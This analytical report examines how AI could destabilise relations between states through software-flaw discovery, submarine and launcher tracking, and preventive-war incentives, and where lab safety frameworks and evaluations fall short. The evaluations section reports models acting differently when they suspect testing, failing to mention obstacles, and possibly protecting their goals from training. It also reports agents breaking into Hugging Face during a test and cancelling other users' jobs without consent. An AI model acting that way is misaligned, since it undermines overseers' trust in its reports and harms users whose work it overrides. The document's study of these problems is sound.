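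Much less is public about China and Russia. China already had a system that passes newly discovered vulnerabilities to the state, which can report them to developers or keep them for attacks. Since 2021 it has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. This system would let China benefit from a boom in flaws found by AI, but it is not a response to Mythos, because it existed before the announcement. The 2025 operation in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of their work also came before the announcement.

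The evidence on Russia is even weaker. GreyNoise thinks the PaperCut attacker probably spoke Russian, but that does not link the attack to the Russian government. Better evidence of a strategic effect would be an official order, a new budget or a change in military planning that referred to Mythos or a similar model. Without such evidence, claims that Mythos started a cyber arms race are mostly speculation.

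### Whether defenders gain in the long run

Carlini and colleagues believe that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers. They compare it to fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but developers now routinely use them to find flaws first. A developer who fixes a flaw before release also protects every user at once, without anyone having to install a patch.

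The argument depends on how quickly programmers create new flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 serious flaws, its developers find and fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, and new code adds 20. The total will gradually fall toward 200, where fixes and new flaws both equal 20 a month. If rapid AI-assisted programming adds 100 flaws a month instead, the total will stay at 1,000. Better searching helps in both cases, but it makes software safer only if the number of new flaws does not grow at the same pace.

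Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. Carlini and colleagues write that the same advances improve both skills, but do not claim that they improve both equally. AI can also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, according to a security executive interviewed by Alspach. A company that fixes only the flaws rated most severe might therefore remain vulnerable.

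Flaws in old equipment are harder to fix. The developer of a power plant's control software may no longer exist, so an AI system could find a flaw that nobody will ever patch. AI that finds flaws could therefore help defenders protect browsers and phones, which update automatically, but help attackers break into hospitals and water systems.

Two statements from November illustrate this difference. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches had peaked. Five days later, *The Express* reported that Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, had warned that a far larger surge was only months away and would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Both could be right, because Linux has thousands of contributors and can absorb more fixes than a local utility. But the total number of disclosed flaws does not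 yet show a peak. Zero Day Clock recorded 57,883 in the first eight months of 2026, or about 7,200 a month, and CVE.ICU's total in mid-November implies roughly 16,000 a month after that, although the two sources may count slightly differently.

The most important sign that defenders were winning would be a fall in the number of damaging breaches. Newer models should also find fewer serious flaws in programs that older models have already searched, and new programs should contain fewer flaws when they are released. The time organisations take to install patches would also have to fall faster than the time attackers take to exploit the flaws. A fall in the number of patches would not be enough, since it could also mean that researchers had stopped looking. IAPS recommends creating a US bureau of cyber statistics to track incidents, including any trends linked to AI.

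## AI advances that could give rivals a reason to attack

AI that finds software flaws has already changed how companies and governments behave. Two larger dangers are still forecasts. AI might help a state find the hidden nuclear weapons that a rival depends on for retaliation, and a state falling behind might attack a rival to stop it from building much more powerful AI. There is no public evidence that either has happened, so neither yet meets the three-part test for harm that comes through a rival's response. The arguments for both rest on theory, experience with older weapons and guesses about how fast AI will improve.

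An advanced AI could give its owner's rivals a reason to attack even if it were fully aligned, meaning that it did what its owner intended.

### How AI might find hidden weapons

States protect their second-strike forces by hardening or hiding them. Concrete and steel protect missile silos, while submarines and truck-mounted launchers survive because an enemy does not know where they are. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that technology was weakening both protections. More accurate warheads make silos easier to destroy, and better sensors make submarines and mobile launchers easier to find.

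Horowitz explains how AI could add to the threat from sensors. On land, drones could watch for mobile launchers over long periods, and algorithms could combine their images with other intelligence quickly enough to follow the launchers almost in real time. Maven already does something similar with ordinary military targets.

A navy could place sensors in narrow passages that submarines use to reach the open ocean, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Detecting a submarine there would show that it had left and roughly where to start looking. AI could then suggest where to search next. The US Office of Naval Research's Task Force Ocean project aimed to collect ocean data and train software to track better than people can.

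A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which gives searchers a clue besides sound. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes attempts to use AI to separate this faint signal from background noise and combine it with other measurements. AI might also speed up the science behind magnetic detection. Superconductors are extremely sensitive to magnetic disturbances but need intense cooling. If AI helped discover ones that work at higher temperatures, navies could use them at sea more easily.

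The paper's main illustration assumes that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as a century at the old pace would have brought. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. In this scenario, before the last one first deploys, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

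The factor of ten in this thought experiment is an assumption. Even with faster research, navies would still have to build and install the sensors. The same AI could speed up research into quieter submarines and better decoys. But a submarine takes years to build and serves for decades, while a navy can replace software and some sensors much more often. Faster science could therefore favour the side hunting submarines, even if both sides had equally good AI.

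### What an attacker would still have to do

A mobile launcher can drive away after an attacker spots it and before a weapon arrives. Suppose it can travel at 40 km an hour in any direction, and a nuclear warhead would destroy it within 3 km of the explosion. Ten minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 6.7 km, and the attacker would need at least five warheads to cover that circle. After 30 minutes, the radius would be 20 km and the attacker would need at least 45 warheads.

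Real launchers have to stay on roads or firm ground, which would reduce these numbers. But the attacker would have to do this for every launcher at once, across a large country, while the owner was trying to hide them. Horowitz thinks so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate.

Submarines raise different problems because an underwater drone has to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, but small drones carry little power and have difficulty communicating through water. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known narrow passages, which should make them easier to find. Horowitz argues that finding even these submarines would require so many sensors that navies would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. He concedes that the danger will grow if all these technologies advance faster than most experts assume, and Pruet and colleagues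 worry that they might.

Fearon is more sceptical. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

An attacker would also have to destroy almost every launcher. The table below assumes that each has the same, independent chance of being destroyed.

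| Launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | Under 0.01% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would still probably face retaliation. But the defender could expect only one launcher to survive, and might prepare to launch on warning long before its rival was willing to attack. Countries with small arsenals would have reason to worry first. Rendall and colleagues argue that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Better tracking could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if the sceptics are right that a disarming attack would be too risky.

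### Confidence and automation

Horowitz's argument that states are more likely to adopt risky automation when they doubt they could retaliate also applies to AI. He expects states that are confident they can retaliate to be less likely to use AI in ways that could cause rapid, accidental escalation. Responding faster would help such a state little, and an error could destroy it. But a state that fears losing its leaders or missiles in the first minutes of a war may accept more risk of error, as the Soviet Union apparently did with Perimeter.

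In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and it decided against an uncrewed nuclear version of its B-21 bomber. Russia, by contrast, has described an uncrewed nuclear torpedo called Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz suggests that Russia may rely more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker. By the same reasoning, he expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to find automation tempting.

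The comparison is a weak test of the theory. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, including missile submarines, so it should be among the more confident states. Horowitz also argues that authoritarian leaders may prefer machines because they distrust their own soldiers, which could explain Russia's choices equally well. Better evidence would be a single country automating more after a rival became better at tracking its forces. Horowitz expects the coming years to help answer the question.

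If Horowitz is right, AI that makes one state's submarines easier to find would give that state a reason to automate more of its nuclear decisions, which would raise the risk of an accidental launch. France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will not use AI in key decisions about nuclear weapons. Horowitz expects states that are less sure of their ability to retaliate to be less willing to sign agreements to that effect, although those states are the most likely to need them.

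Horowitz thinks people often trust a new technology too much at first and too little later. Early on, a government might believe that its AI had located every enemy submarine, and take risks in a crisis that it would otherwise avoid. Later, officers might ignore an AI system that had correctly identified a false alarm.

### When the side that is behind might attack

A state could also become dangerous to its rivals by building better AI in general, without aiming it at their nuclear forces. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. Some strategists expect AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead to dominate everyone else. The owner might use it to design weapons, break into computer networks or build a missile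 defence that no attack could get through.

The leading state would face a commitment problem because it could promise not to exploit this advantage but could not bind itself to keep the promise. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of a series of reports on building controls into AI chips, argues that states could still have an incentive to act first even if an agreement removed the risk of people losing control of AI. Alignment might even increase a rival's fear, because an obedient AI would add to its owner's power, while one its owner cannot control would be hard to use against anyone else.

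A simple model shows when the side that is behind would do better to attack. Suppose state A is ahead and state B is behind. If B waits, there is a chance *q* that A's project gives A a decisive lead, which would cost B a loss *L*. Attacking now costs B an amount *C*, including any retaliation. If an attack were certain to end the project, B would do better to attack when

*qL* > *C*

In words, the expected loss from waiting is greater than the cost of attacking now. But an attack might fail. If it works with probability *s*, B pays *C* and still faces the original danger in the remaining cases, so its expected loss from attacking is *C* + (1 − *s*)*qL*. Attacking is then better when

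*sqL* > *C*

For example, let *L* be 100, *C* be 30 and *q* be 50%. If the attack is certain to work, it prevents an expected loss of 50, which is more than its cost of 30, so B attacks. If the attack has only a 50% chance of working, it prevents an expected loss of 25, so B waits.

### Sudden and gradual gains

Pruet and colleagues argue that a country behind its rival in AI has little reason to attack if the benefits of AI appear gradually, because it may believe it has time to respond. It has a much stronger reason if a sudden improvement could give its rival a decisive advantage.

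The table below shows why, again with invented numbers. In the gradual case, B loses 10 a year to A's lead for up to ten years, but each year B has a 50% chance of catching up, perhaps by copying A's methods, stealing its models or negotiating access to them. In the sudden case, B loses 100 before it can do any of this. If B attacks, it loses 30 and the attack always works.

| | Sudden gain | Gradual gain |
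|---|---|---|
| Loss if B never catches up | 100 | 100 |
| Expected loss if A's project succeeds | 100 | About 20 |
| Cost of attacking now | 30 | 30 |
| B does better to attack if | A's chance of success is above 30% | Never |

Gradual change is safer here because B can expect to recover. If B had no chance of catching up, it would lose the full 100 and have the same reason to attack as under a sudden change. Germany's fear in 1914 of the railways Russia was still building suggests that a slow decline can also frighten a government.

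Steady improvement in AI can also have sudden effects. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a military trap, in which a first move looks attractive but turns out badly several decisions later. If a trap closes after eight decisions, a state whose AI can plan nine decisions ahead can set it, and a rival whose AI can plan only seven ahead will fall into it. A small difference in ability would decide the outcome. AI can also improve abruptly in one field, such as hacking, while advancing more slowly in others.

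### Reasons to doubt a preventive war

Rendall and colleagues see several reasons why governments might not attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to stop the project. The two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, also both have nuclear weapons, and either one seems unlikely to start a war over research that looks harmless.

The first of these reasons may not last. If officials take superintelligence seriously only when a rival's AI is visibly improving itself, they will become afraid when little time is left to negotiate. Nuclear weapons are a better reason for restraint because they make *C* enormous. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

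War could also begin over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. In that case AI might be only one of several causes, as the railways were in 1914.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side starts a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

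Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a deterrence strategy in which states would sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to produce superintelligence. They could do so secretly, launch open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, attack data centres with missiles. A state that expected this response would have little reason to start such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this strategy would cost less and be less likely to fail than a massive AI race.

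In the model above, easier sabotage lowers *C* and vulnerable data centres raise *s*. Both make B's threat more credible, so A should hold back. But they also give B more reason to carry it out if A goes ahead, or if B wrongly believes A has. MAIM therefore depends on the same incentives that make preventive attack dangerous.

Deterrence depends on both sides agreeing about what would provoke an attack. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but no single event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable to a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the danger point may keep moving as chips and algorithms improve. A government that does not share its rival's fears might cross a line without knowing it exists.

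Even if the line were clear, states might not be able to see who had crossed it. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but not the research inside. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI might make important discoveries in a data centre with almost no outward signs. Suppose that 10 out of 100 large data centres contain a dangerous project, and that intelligence agencies flag 90% of those but also 20% of the harmless ones. They would flag 9 dangerous sites and 18 harmless ones, so if a state struck every flagged site, two thirds of its targets would be harmless.

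Even destroying the right building would not erase better algorithms or stop companies from designing better chips, and developers may eventually be able to train advanced AI across many smaller sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think sabotage is more likely to delay progress than to stop it.

They also expect governments to protect important projects much better than companies do now, perhaps by using AI to find and fix software flaws. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, rivals could attack these projects only with missiles. A mistaken report about a single data centre could then lead one nuclear power to bomb another.

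Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence altogether, because a delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe and racing could also lead to nuclear war. They cannot say whether deterrence or racing carries more risk. But the practical objections are strong enough that MAIM seems more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might try than as a stable arrangement.

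Aarne and Petrie suggest a milder version, in which AI chips would need a regularly renewed licence to operate. If each group of countries could withhold licences from the other, the side that was behind could shut down much of its rival's AI without bombing anything. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use this power mainly as leverage to persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology. The scheme would require chips that both sides trusted and nobody could secretly alter, which would be hard to achieve between the governments most likely to need them.

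The two sides might also want different promises. A leading state would rather promise only not to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents or threaten their independence. A state that is behind might want a limit on how far ahead the leader can get. It would have a reason to demand this early, before it lost the economic and military strength to bargain.

### Whether racing is worth it

Supporters of racing think restraint would be more dangerous. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage and that the United States should get it before China. He feared that an authoritarian government could use it to make its rule permanent. He also thought a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend more effort on alignment.

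Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give other arguments that a supporter might make. Advanced AI could cure diseases and increase economic growth, so people would benefit from having it sooner. Slowing AI down could also slow the work of safety researchers, who may need powerful models to study.

They represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if neither raced. They then revise two of the values, where higher numbers are better.

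| Outcome for one state | Case for racing | Revised values |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| It holds back while its rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a race between both states because it would increase the risk of war, misuse and loss of control. They also lower the value of racing alone, since the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. A rival with slightly weaker AI might still be able to defend itself or steal the better model. They report that experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale in 2025, well short of the level needed to stop the most capable governments.

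Even with the revised values, a state never does worse by racing if its choice has no effect on its rival. The argument against racing therefore depends on the claim that restraint makes the rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the state does, but races with probability *r* if the state holds back. With the revised values, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 3(1 − *r*), so holding back is better if *r* is below two thirds. With the original values, *r* would have to be below one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers, but the calculation shows that the disagreement is partly about how rivals respond to each other.

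Restraint also becomes riskier if a rival can race in secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that cooperation would need ways to check that states keep their promises and to punish those that don't. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

The risk of preventive attack is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan in particular. Rendall and colleagues point out that he seems to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence without going to war. A country that announces a race for a decisive advantage gives its rival reason to expect a large and sudden loss, and in the model, attacking is most attractive to a country that expects such a loss.

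### How governments and laboratories see the danger in 2026

American leaders often talk about AI as a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was leading China.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a race to superintelligence has begun. They find little public sign that China is trying to get there first. The United States has also loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power very soon would have good reason not to sell such chips to its main rival, which suggests that Washington is not yet acting as if a decisive lead were close. The evidence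 about China is weaker, because a secret programme might leave few public traces.

Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures for their OpenAI paper, and none felt confident about predicting how AI would affect national security. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told them that AI on its own "could become a central driver of strategic stability". Pruet and colleagues warn that uncertainty may have created a period of "false stability", in which governments put off expensive preparations because experts disagree about whether they will be needed. They ask AI companies to study how much their models speed up science and how much advantage extra computing power gives a country.

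The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, describes three common views of AI: that it is overhyped, that it will be a powerful but manageable technology like electricity, and that it will lead to increasingly autonomous systems that might escape human control. Rival governments could hold different views. If leaders in Washington saw a new data centre as an ordinary investment while leaders in Beijing saw it as the start of a decisive lead, Washington might provoke an attack without realising it.

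## What AI evaluations measure and what they leave out

Before releasing their most advanced models, AI companies test what the models can do and what they tend to do. They may delay or restrict a release because of the results. Nearly all of these evaluations concern the model itself, so they would not show whether a model had given another government a reason to raise its alert level or attack first.

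### What evaluators look for

Some evaluations measure dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. Others measure whether a model follows its instructions, deceives people, or resists correction.

Companies publish many of their evaluation results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, are typical. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reported that the model took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file. The system card also reports more signs that the model could tell when it was being tested, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Anthropic's system card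 for its latest models, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes a new test for whether a model tries to protect its goals from training.

Evaluators have struggled for some time with models that behave differently when tested. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a paper on AI alignment in national security, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time in some evaluations, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often. Evaluators therefore know not to assume that a model will behave in use as it does under test, but they usually still treat everyone else's behaviour as fixed.

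CNAS also warns that a misaligned system might seek tactical success without regard for strategic stability. Aligned systems can be destabilising too, as the submarine tracking example showed.

### What the safety frameworks cover

Companies explain in safety frameworks which severe dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. Three of the most important are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The European Union also has a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the four risks named in that code.

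| Framework | Main dangers covered | Where other actors' responses come in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Threats to international security, without a direct test; competing AI companies |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | "Structural risks", without a test; society's defences |
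| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | The balance between cyber offence and defence |
| EU code | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Not among the four named risks |

Neither Anthropic's nor Google's framework discusses escalation between states or the time leaders have to make decisions. OpenAI's risk categories and the four risks in the EU code do not include these subjects either.

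Anthropic comes closest to naming a strategic effect. One of its thresholds covers AI that could automate or greatly speed up research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or disrupt the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now the company tests only for automated AI research, partly because this is easier to assess. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

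This test is relevant to preventive war, since a rival has the most reason to attack when it expects the other side to gain suddenly. But a rival government would care about the gap between the two countries. Anthropic's progress could double in speed without widening that gap if Chinese companies sped up as much, and steady American progress could widen it if Chinese companies stalled. At this threshold Anthropic recommends protection against theft, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals. These measures address the risk that a hostile state might steal or use the model, but not the risk that it might attack to stop the project.

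Anthropic considers how other AI companies respond to one another, though this reasoning does not extend to states. An earlier version of its policy committed the company to keeping its models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current version makes some commitments conditional, on the grounds that if one company paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. For example, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match one of its highly capable models, it promises to delay that model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

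Google writes that automated AI research could increase structural risks, but it sets no separate test for them. Its framework takes other people's responses into account when they reduce a danger, but not when they increase one. For example, Google recommends only moderate security against theft for a model that greatly helps cyberattackers, partly because automated defences and "social adaptation" could limit the damage. The framework treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of the capability thresholds. A model that was good only at finding missile launchers in satellite images would probably pass, even if it led a rival to adopt launch on warning.

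OpenAI monitors a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. One is that evaluators can measure capabilities that "closely track" the potential for severe harm. Strategic effects are hard to fit to this criterion because the same capability can affect rivals differently. The ability to track missile launchers, for example, threatens small arsenals first. OpenAI does warn that automated hacking could upset the balance between cyber offence and defence, but by this it means that there would be more attacks.

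In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The next month, OpenAI said it would rewrite its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still using the existing thresholds in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

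The EU code leaves some room for strategic effects. Chin notes that it directs attention to risks that move fast, cascade or are hard to reverse, and a military crisis can have all three traits. A company could therefore add such a risk to its own assessment. But companies may have little reason to go beyond the risks the code names. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit the code, uses the same four categories.

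The omission is common across the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' frameworks, finds that most rely on thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Chin treats geopolitical risk as a possible catastrophe of its own, separate from the dangers AI companies typically test for, and observes that researchers often neglect second-order effects. Independent reviewers may not examine these risks either. In November 2026 OpenAI invited four outside organisations to work inside the company, but its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

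### Holding everyone else's behaviour fixed

The gap can be written as an equation. Let *c* be a new AI capability, and let *r*(*c*) be what other actors choose to do in response to it. Without the capability, they do *r*(0). If *H* is the expected harm, the total effect of the capability is

*H*(*c*, *r*(*c*)) − *H*(0, *r*(0)) = [*H*(*c*, *r*(0)) − *H*(0, *r*(0))] + [*H*(*c*, *r*(*c*)) − *H*(*c*, *r*(0))]

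The first bracket after the equals sign is the direct effect, the harm or benefit from the new capability if everyone else behaves as before. An evaluation can help estimate this. The last bracket is the strategic effect, the additional harm or benefit from how other people respond.

Suppose country A builds an AI system that finds country B's mobile missile launchers. In a war, A could then destroy many of them before they fired. The table uses invented numbers to show A's expected loss per year.

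| | Chance of war per year | A's loss in a war | A's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tracking system | 0.1% | 100 | 0.10 |
| Tracking system, B does not react | 0.1% | 60 | 0.06 |
| Tracking system, B adopts launch on warning | 0.3% | 100 | 0.30 |
| Tracking system, B moves its missiles to submarines | 0.05% | 100 | 0.05 |

If B does not react, the system makes A safer, with a direct effect of −0.04. If B adopts launch on warning, the strategic effect is +0.24 and A's expected loss is triple its level before A built the system. If B moves its missiles to submarines that A cannot find, A also ends up safer, even though its tracking system is now useless. A could not learn which of these will happen by testing more carefully how well the system finds launchers.

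The economist Robert Lucas raised a similar objection to economic forecasts in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Forecasters at the time estimated relationships from past data and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that these relationships came from decisions people had made under the old policies, so a new policy could change the relationships.

The best-known example concerns inflation and unemployment. Suppose each percentage point of inflation above what people expect lowers unemployment by half a point, and people expect 2%. A forecaster who treats their expectations as fixed will predict that 6% inflation lowers unemployment by two points. But once workers and companies expect 6%, they build it into wages and prices, and the benefit disappears.

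Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and the limits they face, because these change less than their behaviour. For AI, this would mean studying what a rival government fears as well as how it has acted before. That is harder for a few secretive governments than for millions of consumers. The objection also matters less in some cases. A small policy change may have little effect on behaviour, and most new AI models probably give governments no reason to change their military plans.

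Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called performative prediction, in which a prediction affects the thing it is meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave it this name in *Performative Prediction* (2020). If a bank's model predicts that a borrower will default, for instance, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers normally choose a model *θ* that makes the smallest errors on existing data. Perdomo and colleagues argue that they should look at *D*(*θ*), the data that will exist once the model is in use, and minimise

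PR(*θ*) = E<sub>*Z*∼*D*(*θ*)</sub>[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)]

This is the average error ℓ over cases *Z* drawn from the world as the model has changed it.

Developers often deal with changing behaviour by retraining the model on new data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining converges on a stable model if people don't react too strongly to it. But that model may be worse than another available one. Rival states can get stuck in a similar way. If both have adopted launch on warning, neither may want to abandon it alone, although both might be safer if neither had adopted it. An evaluator who tested this situation repeatedly could correctly report that it was not getting worse.

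The comparison with a bank is too optimistic in one respect. A bank can learn from thousands of loans and correct its mistakes, but governments cannot rerun a nuclear crisis. In a preventive war, a rival would attack before there was a model to retrain.

### A network without defenders

A recent test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, illustrates the assumption of fixed behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) describes a simulated company network whose designers hardened it and did not deliberately plant a way in. The models' safeguards were off, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run.

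Leaving out defenders makes sense if the aim is to find the most a model can do, but the result does not show how often such an attack would succeed against a real company, which might notice the intrusion and cut it off. It also does not show how companies would react to learning that such models exist. They might hire more defenders, which would make the danger smaller than the test suggests. They might also rush to install patches and cause outages like the NSA's.

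### When agents respond to one another

Some researchers have started to test AI agents in groups, where each agent has to deal with what the others do. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents that competed for a limited resource, such as places at a charging station. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back. If more agents tried than the resource could serve, it was overloaded.

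Each agent saw how many had tried in recent rounds and used a small language model to predict the next number. It then tended either to follow the prediction or to do the opposite. In the more sophisticated versions, this tendency could change with experience, and in the most sophisticated one, the agents also formed groups. Johnson ran these versions for 500 rounds, 20 times each, with room for between one and six agents.

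The sophisticated versions caused the fewest overloads when the resource had room for more than about half of the agents, but a much simpler population did best when there was room for fewer than half. With room for only one agent, the version that formed groups overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time.

Each agent in the simple population flipped a weighted coin to decide whether to try to use the resource, with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. With one place and seven agents, this overloads the resource in about 26% of rounds. But Johnson set the probability to suit the number of places, so the coin flips are more like a well-designed rule than a group of less intelligent agents. The title's claim about intelligence is therefore somewhat stronger than this comparison supports.

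The language models were also tiny by current standards, with 124 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Johnson chose them because they could run on a device without an internet connection. He also cites a separate experiment in which larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did even worse at the same kind of game.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five much more capable models in 77 scenarios, comparing one agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they could not.

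As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, while Opus 5 agents never did. In a simulated clinic where agents competed for urgent appointments, Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message each other directly, although they could still read shared patient notes.

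Paliskara and colleagues also found that adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams that shared a computing budget, whatever their size. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above a single agent's 84.3%.

A third experiment shows how sensible individual choices can add up to a poor result. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents chose between two servers. At the final decision, nine jobs remained. One server had just recovered from a failure and could handle six, while the other could handle two. When they learned of the recovery, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose the recovered server, so three jobs failed while the other server went unused.

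An evaluator who tested one of these agents alone would have seen it use the new information correctly. But because eight others made the same choice, the agent had only a two-thirds chance of success. The other server would certainly have accepted it. In two other models, Ezaki and colleagues reduced the problem by giving each agent a different number, with no instructions for using it. The agents then spread out more and completed more jobs.

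These experiments are good evidence that tests of individual agents can miss harm caused by their interaction, but much weaker evidence about rival states. None of the agents had to fear a surprise attack that would leave it unable to respond. A common problem in *Worse Together* was that agents did too little, while in a military crisis the danger is often that leaders act too soon. The remedies also required someone who could appoint a leader or instruct every agent, and no one has that authority over rival governments.

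Johnson's game is somewhat closer to an arms race, because the agents adapt to one another with nobody in charge, but in each version every agent got the same kind of upgrade at once. To test for strategic effects, researchers would give one agent a new ability and observe how the others changed their behaviour.

### The case for testing capabilities

Nobody can predict how a rival will respond to a system without knowing what the system can do. In 1969 American officials could foresee the threat to their missile silos because they had estimates of how many accurate warheads a Soviet missile would be able to carry. Capability evaluations provide the same kind of information about AI. The UK institute's result, for instance, would help anyone studying how governments might react to automated hacking.

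This is a strong defence of the tests, but someone still has to do the rest of the analysis, and neither Anthropic's nor Google's framework requires it. Anthropic's risk reports must analyse the competition in some cases, but only by comparing its models and safeguards with those of other developers. OpenAI has published a paper on international security, but international security is not one of the tracked categories that can stop a release under its framework.

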